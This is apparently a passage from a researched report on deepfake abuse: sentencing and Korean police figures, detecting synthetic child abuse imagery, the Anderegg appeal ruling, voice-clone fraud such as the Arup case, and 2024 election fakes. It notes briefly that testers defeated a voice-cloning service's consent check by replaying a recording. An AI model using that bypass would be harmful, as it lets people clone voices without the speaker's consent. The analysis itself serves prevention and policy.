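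At a September hearing, the court was urged to jail him, according to The Queenslander's *'I will heal': deepfake porn survivor's courageous vow* (2026).

The 15-year American sentence and Yeates's suspended sentence in Australia are not directly comparable, because Yeates had no child-imagery charge. The Australian maximum for his offence is more than three times the American one, and his suspended term is longer than the most an American judge could impose for one adult deepfake count. As his sentence illustrates, a young first offender can avoid prison even when the maximum is high.

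New Zealand's first sentence for sharing deepfake pornography also involved no prison time. In May 2026, a judge sentenced a 21-year-old who had used photos of four women to 24 months of intensive supervision (Higgins, 2026, *First NZ sentencing for creating, sharing deepfake porn images*).

Australian authorities have also used other laws. Information Age's *Deepfake creator jailed over sexualised images* reports that a Brisbane man received two years, which he had already served while awaiting the outcome, for 17 offences including stalking and distributing child exploitation material. In a separate civil case, a court ordered a penalty of A$343,500 for posting deepfakes of Australian women, according to eSafety's *Court orders $343,500 penalty for posting deepfakes of Australian women*. In civil cases, the regulator doesn't have to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, but a financial penalty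 hurts only people who have the money to pay it.

### South Korea's police figures

South Korea has the largest enforcement record. In August 2024, news broke of Telegram chat rooms where members shared sexual deepfakes of people they knew, and on August 28 police began a nationwide crackdown.

| Period | What police counted | Number | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 to 2023 | Reports | 527 | 0.5 |
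| January 1 to August 27, 2024 | Reports | 445 | 1.9 |
| August 28 to October 14, 2024 | Reports | 476 | 9.9 |
| October 15 to about November 28, 2024 | Reports | 173 | 3.8 |
| November 2024 to October 2025 | Reports | 1,553 | 4.3 |
| January 1 to August 27, 2024 | Suspects | 267 | 1.1 |
| August 28, 2024 to March 31, 2025 | Suspects | 963 | 4.5 |
| January to July 2026 | Suspects | 419 | 2.0 |

The first figure comes from The Star's *Police* (2024), and the next two from The Phnom Penh Post's *South Korean police nab 474 suspects over deepfake sex crimes*. The fourth is an inference from The Asia Business Daily's *4 out of 5 Suspects in 'Deepfake Sexual Crime' Are Teenagers*. That article gives 649 cases for January to November 2024, which can't be right, because police had already received 921 by mid-October. But it also gives a rate of 6.98 a day since the crackdown began. At that rate,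 649 cases take 93 days, so the count must have begun in late August and cover only reports since the crackdown, 173 of them after October 14.

The 1,553 figure is also a count of reports. The Korea Times' *As deepfake sex crimes surge, Korea's response struggles to keep pace* (2026) describes these as cases police detected and puts them at 35.2% of all cybersex crime. But 1,553 is 35.2% of the 4,413 cybersex crimes that people reported, not of the 3,411 that police solved (both totals are from The Korea Herald, 2025).

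Seol's *Police crack down on teen deepfake crimes* gives the figures for suspects up to March 2025. The 2026 number is less well supported because it comes from ThreatCluster's *South Korea Arrests 419 Suspects in Major Deepfake Crime Crackdown* (2026), a brief summary of a newspaper report.

Police detained only 59 of the 963 suspects (6%), although news reports describe them all as "arrested". The rest stayed free while their cases went ahead. The police figures don't show how many suspects were convicted. Before the 2024 law, about half of the perpetrators who went to trial got suspended sentences, according to an analysis by the broadcaster MBC cited by NPR.

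Korea's police identified 963 suspects in seven months, though the country has less than a sixth of America's population. That count can't be fairly compared with the three federal defendants in the United States, because it includes cases that American local police would handle. Still, it shows that police can find many offenders when the government makes it a priority.

### What makes cases hard

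Police need to identify a suspect, and often only the platform has a record of who it is. Korean police sent 26,697 data requests to foreign messaging services and platforms and got answers to about 58%, The Korea Times reports. Korea was invited in 2023 to join the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, the treaty through which the Americans shared their evidence with France, but hasn't joined.

But some offenders are careless. The FBI identified the New Jersey defendant by matching his profile picture on an adult site to his driving records, according to Beck. Offenders who target acquaintances are also easier to find than strangers, because victims can often guess who had access to the photo.

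Of the 573 suspects Korean police had identified by November 2024, 463 were teenagers, including 94 aged 10 to 13, who were too young for criminal punishment. The courts have other options for older teenagers, but these are rarely as severe as the statutory maximum. Cho Seung-no, a cybercrime investigator in Seoul, told a forum in August 2026 that many young suspects had treated the fakes as entertainment to share with friends and did not realise they were committing a serious offence.

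The Strahler case shows the harm that limited police capacity can do. Local officers had his confession early in 2025, yet he kept harassing women until June, and the later victims might have been spared if the FBI had taken the case sooner. Courts are also still learning about AI tools. AAP's *Abhorrent AI sextortionist wins bid to leave prison* describes an Australian hearing about a man's access to such tools, where prosecutors suggested letting him use Google Gemini, although it can generate images.

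### Do the laws deter anyone?

In the Australian civil case, Justice Longbottom accepted that penalties can act as a general deterrent, according to McGlynn, who gave evidence in the case (*Prof McGlynn's Expert Testimony Key to Landmark Deepfake Abuse Case in Australia*). This is a reasonable assumption for a judge to make, but it does not measure whether penalties deter people.

Korean police have come closest to claiming a measured effect from enforcement. In 2024 they said that active arrests had slowed the crime after reports peaked at an average of 17.57 a day, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Police Arrest 506 Deepfake Sexual Crime Suspects and Detain 23 This Year*. Reports did fall steeply, but the peak followed weeks of news about the Telegram rooms, when many victims probably came forward about older fakes. Reports would have fallen as that backlog cleared, even without arrests.

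The rate before the crackdown, 1.9 reports a day, is a better baseline. Reports more than doubled to 4.3 a day in the year to October 2025, after the tougher law took effect. This doesn't prove that the law failed, because publicity and more responsive police encourage victims to report. Generators also improved, which would have increased the abuse under any law.

Police identified about two deepfake suspects a day from January to July 2026, less than half the rate during the first crackdown. Fewer people may be making intimate deepfakes, or police may be looking less hard. Police also solved fewer cybersex crimes of all kinds. They solved 1,446 cases between November 17, 2025 and June 2026, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Teenager Referred to Prosecutors for Producing and Distributing Deepfake Sexual Crime Content* (2026), which is about a third fewer per day than in the previous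 year. This wider fall doesn't show which explanation is right, because it could come from less police work as easily as from less crime.

A fairer test would compare reports of deepfakes with reports of hidden-camera filming, an older crime that the same police handle. If the 2024 law deterred people, deepfake reports should have fallen relative to hidden-camera reports.

There is a simpler reason to expect little deterrence so far. Criminologists have generally found that the likelihood of being caught matters more than the length of the sentence, and that likelihood is small. In UNICEF Innocenti's surveys of children, under 1% of cases reached the police or a support service. In South Korea, police made arrests in 48% of cases of fake sexual material in 2023, and about half of those tried got suspended sentences. Multiplying the three gives

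0.01 × 0.48 × 0.5 = 0.0024

or roughly one chance in 400 of going to prison. The numbers come from different places and the calculation assumes that every suspect stands trial, so the real chance was probably lower still. Raising the maximum from five years to seven changes none of the three. Doubling the share of victims who go to the police would double the result.

Punishment outside the courts may matter more to teenagers. In May 2026 a high school student in South Korea allegedly made and shared deepfakes of three classmates. By July 22 police had sent the case to prosecutors, and the school's violence committee had reportedly ordered the student to transfer. Other pupils would have noticed the student's absence within weeks, well before any court could pass sentence, though nobody seems to have studied whether such transfers discourage others from making deepfakes.

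## Why is synthetic child abuse imagery harder to contain?

Synthetic child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is hard to contain because police and platforms developed their controls for recordings of real children, which offenders copy and pass on for years. Large platforms have blocked known files for more than a decade, but a generator can make a new picture for every request, and the child in it may not exist. CSAM should otherwise be the easiest kind of synthetic media to control, because moderators don't have to ask whether the person shown consented and many countries punish possession as well as sharing.

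### Matching known files

The simplest control is an exact hash, a fingerprint of the image file. A match is almost never a mistake, but resizing the image, as many platforms do automatically, changes the hash and prevents a match.

A perceptual hash changes only slightly when the picture changes slightly. In a simple version, software shrinks the picture to a small greyscale grid and records whether each cell is brighter than its neighbour. Making 64 such comparisons produces a string of 64 ones and zeros. A resized copy might differ from the original in two or three places, while an unrelated picture would differ in about 32. The platform declares a match when fewer than a set number of places differ.

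Suppose the limit is 10 differences. If the digits were random, the chance that two unrelated pictures match would be

(number of strings within 10 differences) ÷ 2⁶⁴ ≈ (1.8 × 10¹¹) ÷ (1.8 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 1 in 100 million

The software compares each upload with every entry on the list, so even a small chance of a false match adds up. With a million entries, about one innocent upload in 100 would match something. Working systems therefore use longer strings.

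The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) shares its list of hashes with internet companies, according to its *Analysis of Report Remove*. The charity added 317,101 images and videos to the list in 2025 (*Annual Report 2025*).

A newly generated picture has no earlier copy, so it matches nothing on the list except by accident. Somebody has to find it, and an analyst has to assess it, before a platform can block the next copy. If a file appears n times and analysts list it after its first appearance, the list can stop at most (n − 1) ÷ n of the appearances. That is 99% for a recording posted 100 times, 50% for a generated picture posted twice, and none for one posted once. The list could not have stopped the pictures of children that researchers estimated Grok had made on X, because they were new.

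Hashes still help with synthetic images that circulate. According to the IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*, British law treats an AI image that looks like a photograph as a photograph, and the charity puts such images on the same hash list as photographs.

### Classifiers for unseen material

A classifier can flag a file that nobody has listed. It works like a deepfake detector, but developers train it on confirmed abuse images and harmless pictures. Since possessing the abuse images is a crime for almost everyone, developers usually need help from police or another body allowed to hold them. The same restriction makes it hard for outsiders to check how well a classifier works.

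Here too, most flags can be false alarms because the material being sought is rare. In an invented example, one upload in 100,000 is previously unseen CSAM, and a classifier catches 80% of it but wrongly flags 0.1% of everything else. Fewer than one flag in 100 would be correct. With a stricter setting that caught 40% and wrongly flagged 0.001%, about 29% of flags would be correct, but the classifier would miss most of the material.

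Wrongly flagging a photo as child abuse imagery can be very damaging. In 2022 The New York Times reported that Google's software had flagged photos that a father in San Francisco had taken of his toddler for a doctor. Google closed his account and reported him. The police cleared him, but Google did not restore the account.

Analysts can also misjudge age, because many teenagers look like adults. IWF's *Annual Data & Insights Report 2025* (2026) explains that analysts often ask police forces and other partners to confirm an older teenager's age, partly with the help of a British police database of abuse images. They can't do this for a child who doesn't exist, so they can only judge how old the figure in the picture looks.

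### Working from a picture to a child

Blocking a file doesn't protect the child in it, so police also try to find out who the child is and whether the abuse is continuing. They compare an unfamiliar image with databases of earlier cases, since another picture from the same series may show the face or the room more clearly. They also look for clues in the background, such as a school uniform, a plug socket or a brand sold in only one country. Europol, the EU's police agency, publishes cropped pictures of such objects and asks the public to identify them. Internet records may lead to the person who uploaded the file.

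A fully synthetic image can contain the same kinds of clue, but they cannot lead investigators to a victim. In 2025, the charity identified 8,029 realistic AI images and videos, equal to about 2.5% of the files it added to its hash list. If investigators wasted the same share of their effort, the loss would be small, but the true share of synthetic files may be higher. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) reports that analysts often recognise material as synthetic only because they know the victim. They are probably more likely to mistake a fake for a recording when they have never seen the child.

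Dismissing a real photograph as AI-made is a worse mistake than treating an AI-made image as real, because it could leave a child with an abuser. Offenders may also try to make real photographs look computer-generated. Police therefore have good reason to treat doubtful images as real, even though they will spend time searching for children who don't exist.

Other synthetic images show real children whom nobody has physically abused, such as the boys whose faces James Strahler used in Ohio. Police still need to find these children, because they may need support and their families may know the person who made the images. An officer who mistook such an image for a record of an assault might suspect the wrong people.

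Offenders also make new images of children whose abuse is already on record. The IWF's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’* (2026) says the AI videos the IWF found in 2025 often included real, recognisable victims. An investigator who didn't know the old case might think a child rescued years ago was in danger again. The victim, who may now be an adult, has to live with new images as well as the old ones.

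The liar's dividend also applies to child abuse imagery. Some offenders claim that genuine evidence of abuse is AI-made and shows no real child, which the IWF calls the "deepfake defence". This claim is easier to rebut once police have identified the child, which gives them another reason to identify victims.

### What the British figures measure

IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) reports that 8,029 realistic AI images and videos of child sexual abuse were identified in 2025, 14% more than in 2024. This total combines two very different trends.

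| What IWF counted | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic AI images and videos | About 7,040 (implied by the 14% rise) | 8,029 | +14% |
| Images only | About 7,030 (implied) | 4,586 | About −35% |
| Videos only | 13 | 3,443 | About 265 times as many |
| Reports containing realistic AI material | 193 | 491 | +154% |

*Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (The Independent, 2026) describes a rise in reports. One report can contain many files, so the number of reports can more than double while the number of images falls.

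The 260-fold rise in videos, which the charity has publicised widely, starts from only 13 videos in 2024. If analysts had found another 13 that year, the rise would have been halved to about 130-fold. The 2025 total is more useful. It amounts to more than nine videos a day, and about 5% of all the criminal videos the charity confirmed that year. The rise is probably real, because several open video models came out in 2025 and the charity's analysts saw offenders adopt them at once.

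The AI videos were also more extreme. Analysts put 65% of them in Category A, the most severe of three grades in British law, compared with 43% of other criminal videos. The gap was smaller among still images, at 23% for AI images and 15% for others. One likely reason the AI imagery is more severe is that an offender with a generator doesn't need access to a child. Another is that the other imagery includes pictures teenagers took of themselves, which are less likely to show the most severe abuse.

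The number of images rose again in 2026. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports 6,310 in the first half of the year, against 4,512 in all of 2025 (the IWF's own figure for 2025 is slightly higher, at 4,586). The count fell by a third in 2025, then almost tripled its pace in 2026. Swings this large probably depend partly on where analysts looked. Some creators make large sets of pictures of the same child, so finding one collection can change the total a lot. The IWF warns that its findings do not measure global prevalence.

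Children's own reports depend less on analysts' searches. Report Remove, which the charity runs with the helpline Childline, lets British under-18s ask for sexual images of themselves to be taken down. IWF's *Hundreds of kids say their images have been turned into AI-abuse* (2026) counts 420 reports of suspected faked imagery in the first half of 2026, against 397 in all of 2025. Analysts confirmed illegal imagery in 268 of the 420, compared with 221 of the 397.

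"Faked" is the child's judgment, and it includes ordinary photo editing as well as AI. Children could first select it in 2025, so some of the rise may come from more of them noticing the option. Submissions of all kinds also rose by at least half in 2025. If they grew by another half in 2026 and the share involving suspected fakes stayed the same, there would have been about 300 such reports in six months. The actual number was about 120 higher, which suggests that fakes now make up a larger share of what children report.

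### What the American figures count

American platforms must report apparent child sexual abuse material to the CyberTipline, run by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. In 2023, about 4,700 of its 36.2 million reports were flagged as involving AI, according to NAAG's *Synthetic Abuse, Real Consequences* (2026). In 2025, it received more than 400,000 AI-linked reports, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026). Childlight, a child-safety research institute, calculated the increase at more than 8,400%.

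Childlight itself cautions that reporting practices can make the rise in reports look like a surge in AI-made CSAM. The AI-linked category includes attempts to make abuse images, the use of AI tools on existing abuse files, and the exploitation of children through chat. An offender who uploads an old photograph to a chatbot is counted even if the chatbot generates nothing. NCMEC could not tell what part AI had played in more than 200,000 of the reports because companies had given too little detail. The other 200,000 or so would still be about 40 times the 2023 figure, but some of that rise may reflect more companies scanning for AI misuse.

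One company's reports can make the totals hard to interpret. In 2025 Amazon sent 1.1 million reports about content its AI model had found, and NCMEC classed none of them as containing actionable information about an offender or a victim. Childlight mentions these reports when discussing that year's 21.3 million CSAM reports, but does not say whether they count toward the 400,000. If they don't, the 400,000 omits many reports with some connection to AI, and if some do, it is an even weaker measure of new images.

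NCMEC has also identified more than 275 direct victims in cases involving AI-made CSAM across 2024 and 2025. This is a minimum because many victims are never identified by police, but unlike the number of reports, it is a count of children. Childlight recommends separate categories for fully synthetic images, altered pictures of identifiable children, and mixtures of real and synthetic material. Investigators could also use these categories to see which reports involve a child they can find.

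### What the Anderegg ruling protects

Whether a picture shows a real child also matters in American constitutional law. In October 2023, Meta reported that an Instagram user had sent a minor what looked like AI-made abuse images. Investigators traced the account to Steven Anderegg, a software engineer in Wisconsin, and allege that he made hundreds of images of children with Stable Diffusion on his laptop. Prosecutors charged him with producing, distributing and possessing obscene images of minors, and with sending them to a child under 16. The district judge dismissed only the possession charge.

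On August 25, 2026, three judges of the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, upheld that dismissal. The opinion in *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg* (Lee, 2026) relies on four Supreme Court cases.

| Case | Material | What the Supreme Court decided |
|---|---|---|
| Stanley v. Georgia (1969) | Obscene films | A state may not punish someone merely for having them at home |
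| New York v. Ferber (1982) | Sexual images of real children | A state may punish distribution, even if the images are not obscene |
| Osborne v. Ohio (1990) | Sexual images of real children | A state may punish possession, even at home |
| Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition (2002) | Computer-made images of children who don't exist | Congress may not ban them without requiring that they be obscene |

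In American law, material is obscene if it appeals to a prurient interest in sex, shows sexual conduct in a patently offensive way and lacks serious value. After the 2002 decision, Congress passed a narrower law against obscene images of minors, which applies whether or not the child exists. None of the four cases dealt with obscene images of nonexistent children kept in someone's home.

The government argued that Stanley didn't apply because Anderegg's computer and software had crossed state lines, but the judges replied that the films in Stanley almost certainly had too. The government also argued that Stanley covered only images of adults, but the judges held that the reasoning in Stanley rested on the privacy of the home, not on what the films showed.

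The remaining question was whether the government had a strong enough reason to make an exception, as it has for images of real children. The government argued that offenders could use synthetic images to groom children, that the images could make abuse seem normal, that a ban would shrink the market for real CSAM, and that prosecutors would struggle to prove that an image showed a real child. The Supreme Court had rejected each of these arguments in 2002, and the judges considered themselves bound by that decision despite "some misgivings".

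The Supreme Court had left room for evidence of a "significantly stronger, more direct connection" between synthetic images and abuse, but the government largely repeated its old arguments. The judges reviewed the research themselves but reached no firm conclusion. A US Sentencing Commission study found that 43.9% of people sentenced for possessing CSAM had also engaged in aggravating conduct, but this doesn't show that the images caused it. According to an earlier commission report, most research did not find that viewing such images, without other risk factors, causes people to commit sexual offences. The IWF, by contrast, states flatly that AI-made material increases the risk of abuse.

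### What remains criminal

The ruling protects only private possession of such images, not making or trading them. Anderegg still faces charges for production, distribution and sending images to a minor, and he has not yet been tried on them. The protection for possession comes from the privacy of the home, and the Supreme Court has refused to extend it to selling, importing or transporting obscene material. Someone who downloads such images can therefore still be charged with receiving them.

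Possession with intent to distribute is also a crime, even when the image is a drawing. In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, Hall and Carpenter (2026) asked the Supreme Court to hear the case of a man convicted under the same law over a hand-drawn cartoon on his computer.

The ruling also does not cover images of real children, because the government conceded that Anderegg's images depicted no actual child. In 2002 the Supreme Court described altered photographs of real children as closer to the material in Ferber, because they affect those children's interests. An AI nude of a classmate is therefore outside the ruling, as is any recording of abuse.

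So the main effect is to remove the charge that is often easiest to prove. Police who find images on a laptop can usually show that the owner had them, but it may be harder to show who made them or how they got there. If the owner says the images are synthetic, prosecutors have to prove that at least one shows a real child to get a possession conviction.

Lee also asked the Supreme Court for guidance in a concurring opinion that Judge Kolar joined. In it, Lee notes that two justices foresaw the problem in 2002, according to LAW.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), which reprints both opinions. Justice Thomas wrote then that the government might have a compelling interest in a narrow ban if technology ever made the laws against real abuse images impossible to enforce. Calvert (2026), in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must in the Age of GenAI*, also thinks the Supreme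 Court should clarify the law.

Britain does not have this gap, because it treats realistic AI images as photographs. Some EU countries have no law against AI-made abuse images, according to the IWF, although a proposed directive would require them to criminalise making and sharing such images.

### Abuse images in the training data

Lee's concurrence raised another argument that the government had not made, that image generators may have learned from pictures of real abuse. PACT's *Federal Appeals Court Holds that Home Possession of AI-Generated CSAM* (2026), a statement by a child-protection group, argues more broadly that AI-generated abuse images are "not created in a vacuum". The argument is much stronger where the training data include abuse, because every generator learns from existing pictures and most of those are harmless.

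Developers trained early versions of Stable Diffusion on parts of LAION-5B, a list of more than five billion links to captioned pictures on the web that a German non-profit published in 2022. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported 3,226 suspected child abuse images among the links, and outside experts confirmed about 1,000. The true number was probably higher, because many links no longer worked and he found many of the images with perceptual hashes, which can only find images that somebody has already listed.

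LAION withdrew the dataset and released a cleaned version in August 2024, with more than 2,000 links removed. This could not change models that developers had already trained or copies people had already downloaded. It is also unclear how much the suspected images, about one in 1.8 million entries, contributed to the models' abilities. A model that has learned to depict children and adult nudity separately may be able to combine them, as Stability AI's founder acknowledged in 2022.

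Lee suggested that demand for synthetic images might increase demand for real ones to train models on, which would bring the case closer to Osborne. LAION-5B is weak evidence for this, because its makers collected links automatically and weren't seeking abuse images. Offenders' deliberate training of models on known victims is better evidence. IWF says this happens often, and it found subscription services offering models of particular children, some clearly based on known victims. A prosecutor who could document that trade might show the more direct connection the Supreme Court asked for.

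### Testing a model without breaking the law

Developers usually test a model for dangerous abilities by trying to elicit them, but with CSAM a successful test creates an illegal image. The Anderegg ruling does little to protect American testers, because it protects possession at home but leaves the production charge in place. A company can lawfully remove abuse images from its training data and test whether its filters block adult nudity, but neither step directly shows whether the finished model can produce CSAM.

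In November 2025 the British government proposed letting authorised testers, including AI developers and child-protection organisations, legally check whether models can generate child abuse imagery. The Internet Watch Foundation, which would be an obvious candidate, welcomed the plan. The charity already has trained analysts and permission to handle illegal images, so it could run these tests more safely than most companies.

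The plan gives testers permission but does not require companies to use them. IWF points out that no British law requires companies to test models before release or to share the results. In a poll of 2,204 British adults that IWF published in March 2026, 78% agreed that companies should have to test for AI-related harms before release. However, a question worded that way is easy to agree with.

Testing is also less effective for open models, because it covers only the version the developer publishes and not what users add afterward. This is one reason Britain has also made it a crime to adapt models to produce child abuse imagery.

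## How well were voice scams and election fakes contained?

Unlike synthetic abuse imagery, a cloned voice on the phone does harm only if the listener believes it, so one successful check can stop the crime. The outcome depends on whether people check and whether the fraudster controls what they use to check.

### The Arup transfers

In January 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of the British engineering firm Arup received an email that seemed to come from the company's chief financial officer in the UK, inviting him to a video meeting about confidential transactions. Fortune (2024) reported that he put aside his initial suspicions and later transferred about $25 million in 15 payments. He discovered the fraud only when he checked with the company. According to Hong Kong Free Press (2024), the fraudsters had impersonated everyone else on the call, using video and audio from YouTube.

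The fake was less sophisticated than it sounds. According to the Hong Kong government's *Combating frauds involving deepfake*, the fraudsters had recorded the meeting in advance, ended it on a pretext, and sent the remaining instructions by text message. Because nobody on the screen could respond to the employee, one unexpected question might have exposed them.

In the World Economic Forum's *This happens more frequently than people realize* (2025), Arup's chief information officer, Rob Greig, called the crime "technology-enhanced social engineering" because the criminals had not broken into any of the company's systems. Greig later tried to make a live deepfake of himself with open-source software, which took about 45 minutes and was not very convincing.

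### Checks that work however good the fake is

Hong Kong police advise people to ask a suspicious caller to turn their head and to watch for glitches. That advice will become less useful as live face-swapping improves. The police also recommend phoning to verify any request for money, which works however good the fake is.

A call to verify a request has to go to a number the person already had. The Arup employee received an email and then joined a video meeting, but the fraudsters set up both. The British consumer group Which? tells bank customers to break off contact and ring the number on their card, or 159, a UK number that connects callers to their own bank.

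Calling back to check a payment request costs little compared with the possible loss. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts 24,768 cases of business email compromise, in which criminals pose as a manager or supplier to redirect a payment. Victims lost $3.05 billion, an average of about $123,000 per case. If a call takes $10 of staff time and always exposes fraud, calling back saves money on average when more than one request in 12,300 is fraudulent (10 ÷ 123,000). If calls expose only half of frauds, the threshold is about one in 6,150.

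If a company requires a second approver, criminals must fool two people. At Arup, they would have had to do this for 15 transfers. The rule fails if both employees join the same fake meeting, so the second approver should confirm the request separately. Delaying unusual payments also helps. A security specialist interviewed by Construction Briefing recommends slowing down doubtful payments, since stolen money can leave the receiving account within seconds.

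The problem is harder for families, because a caller who sounds like a crying grandchild leaves little time to think, and the real grandchild may not answer the phone. Families can agree in advance on a code word to ask for, which a scammer can't extract from videos. ThePrint also lists such "safe words" among the best practices in corporate training. They are free, but they work only if a frightened person remembers to ask, and nobody seems to have measured how often people do.

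Voice clones can also defeat the voice checks that banks use to identify callers. These checks convert a caller's speech into numbers and compare them with a stored set, and many cloners start from a similar numerical description of the target's voice. In February 2023, a journalist got into his own Lloyds Bank account with a clone of his voice. In July 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, complained that some institutions still accepted a voice as proof of identity. The City of London Police, the national lead force for fraud, has received reports from victims who believe that criminals used cloned audio to get past telephone-banking security. The victims may be wrong about the method, but the journalist's test shows that it can work. A bank can prevent the attack by asking customers to confirm the call in its app.

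### Do cloning services check for consent?

Voice-cloning services could stop some scams earlier by checking that the speaker agreed to be cloned. Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* (March 2025) found that four of the six services it examined took no basic steps to prevent unauthorised cloning. According to NBC Miami's coverage of the study, ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo only required users to tick a box saying they had permission. Resemble AI asked for a live recording, but the testers got past this by playing an existing recording from a computer. Descript required the speaker to read out a specific consent statement, which was somewhat effective.

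Even Descript's check has a gap. Someone could use another service to clone the voice and have the clone read the statement, so the check depends partly on how careful Descript's competitors are. The services may have improved since the test, but open models still don't require consent, so these checks probably stop mainly people who act on impulse.

### What the fraud figures count

Police figures on AI-related fraud depend heavily on what victims notice and report.

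| Source | Period | What makes a report "AI-related" | Reports | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FBI | 2025 | The complaint mentions AI | 22,364 | $893 million |
| City of London Police | April 2024 to March 2025 | The victim identified AI as a factor | 193 | £1.2 million |
| City of London Police | April 2025 to March 2026 | The victim identified AI as a factor | 956 | £9.6 million |

The FBI's test is very broad. A complaint about a sham fund that claimed to trade with AI would meet it, even if the criminals used no AI themselves. But the FBI acknowledges that many victims never learn that a voice or chat message was synthetic, and the count misses their complaints. Nobody knows whether the overcounting or the undercounting is larger.

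Investment scams make up $632 million of the FBI's total, or 71%. In these scams, AI may write the messages or fake a celebrity's endorsement. Business email compromise involving AI accounts for $30 million, which is about 1% of all losses to that crime and only slightly more than Arup alone lost. "Distress" scams, in which a caller imitates a relative in trouble, account for just over $5 million, although many victims are probably too ashamed to report them. The FBI's breakdown by type of crime covers only 13,496 of the 22,364 complaints and about $799 million of the losses.

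British reports rose almost fivefold in a year, which is better evidence of a trend because the police used the same description in both years. But victims have also become more likely to suspect AI, and the police replaced their reporting service during the second year. American losses are about 70 times British losses, though America has only about five times as many people. Different definitions probably explain much of that gap.

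British banks' records include scam payments whether or not anyone suspected AI. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) reports that losses from impersonation scams, fake invoices and "CEO fraud", the type that hit Arup, each fell to a record low in 2025. Voice-cloning tools were better and cheaper than ever that year. UK Finance, which represents the banks, credits prevention and customer education for the fall. British banks also check whether the name on a payment matches the receiving account, which would catch some of these scams however convincing the caller was.

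Losses to investment, purchase and romance scams reached record highs, and total theft rose by 4% to £1.28 billion. Calling back is much less useful against these three types of scam because the victim has no genuine contact to call. For example, someone who believes in a fake investment platform will ring the platform itself. The figures are consistent with verification working against scammers who impersonate a known person but not against those who invent a new one, though they don't prove that verification caused the fall in impersonation scams.

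Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most people who were tricked into making a payment. In the first year, victims got back 88% of the losses covered by the rules. UK Finance, the banking trade body, points out that the criminals still keep the money. It wants technology and telecoms companies to share the cost of reimbursement, which would also benefit its members.

### Why forecasts of losses are weak evidence

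In one of the most quoted forecasts, Deloitte estimated that generative AI could enable $40 billion of fraud losses in the United States by 2027, up from $12.3 billion in 2023. The 2023 figure is close to the $12.5 billion that people reported losing to all internet crime that year, according to the FBI, and most of that had no known connection to AI. If total losses reach $40 billion, the forecast may look correct, but the total wouldn't show how much AI contributed.

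Growth rates can mislead in the same way. A World Economic Forum article (2025) says that deepfake videos are increasing by 900% a year, but doesn't give the starting number. In June 2024 a Hong Kong legislator cited a study that had found a tenfold annual rise in deepfake scams there. The government replied that police had received three such cases since they began counting in 2023. Police had surely missed some, but a growth rate based on a security company's own customers may not hold for a whole city.

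Consultancies and security companies also sell protection against the losses they predict. Their forecasts may be right, but readers can't check them without a published baseline, a definition of AI-enabled fraud and a method for estimating what the losses would have been without AI.

### Prosecuting a voice fraud

Prosecutors don't need a special deepfake law when someone uses a voice clone to steal. On November 24, 2026, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Port St. Lucie Man Sentenced to 47 Months in Prison* (2026) announced the sentence of David Anthony Sanchez of Florida. Sanchez had posed online as the streamer N3ON and as N3ON's representative, and persuaded a cryptocurrency project's organisers that N3ON would promote it. He signed agreements in N3ON's name and sent an AI-generated voice recording to confirm the deal. The organisers transferred about $260,000 in cryptocurrency.

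Sanchez pleaded guilty to money laundering and aggravated identity theft. Aggravated identity theft carries a mandatory two years on top of any other sentence, so it accounts for about half of his 47 months. Neither charge depends on the use of AI. The organisers could have discovered the fraud by contacting N3ON through an account they had found themselves, which is similar to calling back on a known number.

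### The election fakes of 2024

Before the many national elections of 2024, officials expected deepfakes to do serious damage. Tech Policy Press quotes Věra Jourová, then a vice-president of the European Commission, describing deepfakes of politicians as "an atomic bomb" that could change how people vote. Farid wrote in *Will AI-Generated Misinformation Impact the Results of the 2024 Presidential Election?* (Farid and McIsaac, 2024) that AI-generated misinformation would "definitely" have an impact, though nobody knew how large.

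The clearest attempt came in New Hampshire two days before its January primary. Up to 20,000 voters received a robocall that used a clone of President Biden's voice to discourage them from voting. According to PolitiFact, a New Orleans magician made the audio in 20 minutes for $1 at the request of political consultant Steve Kramer. Biden won the primary by more than 50,000 votes, so the call could not have changed the winner even if it had kept every recipient at home.

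Officials quickly found those responsible for the call but were much less successful at punishing them. They announced an investigation the next day and traced the call through the phone companies. The Federal Communications Commission fined Kramer $6 million, and one of the companies that carried the calls paid $1 million. But a New Hampshire jury acquitted Kramer of all criminal charges in June 2025, after his defence argued that the primary was a meaningless poll because the national party had not sanctioned it. He said he would not pay the fine.

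In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton examined every case in Wired magazine's database of AI use in elections worldwide in 2024. They judged whether the makers of each case meant to deceive and estimated what similar content would have cost without AI.

Kapoor and Narayanan found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. One candidate with laryngitis openly used a voice clone to speak to voters, and Venezuelan journalists used AI presenters to avoid reprisals. The other 39 were deceptive, but Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that making each one with actors or ordinary editing software would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars. At $500 each, all 39 would have cost less than $20,000.

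The database covers only fakes that someone reported, so it probably misses many that circulated in private chats. It also counts a fake with ten viewers the same as one with ten million. The cost estimates are the two researchers' judgments, and they don't account for the advantage of making a fake in 20 minutes on the eve of a vote.

The Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, also found no significant evidence that AI had changed any election result, according to Tech Policy Press. It counted 16 AI fakes that went viral during the British general election and 11 in the European and French elections combined. The institute cautioned that there was little data on how such fakes affect voters.

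### Votes in 2025 and 2026

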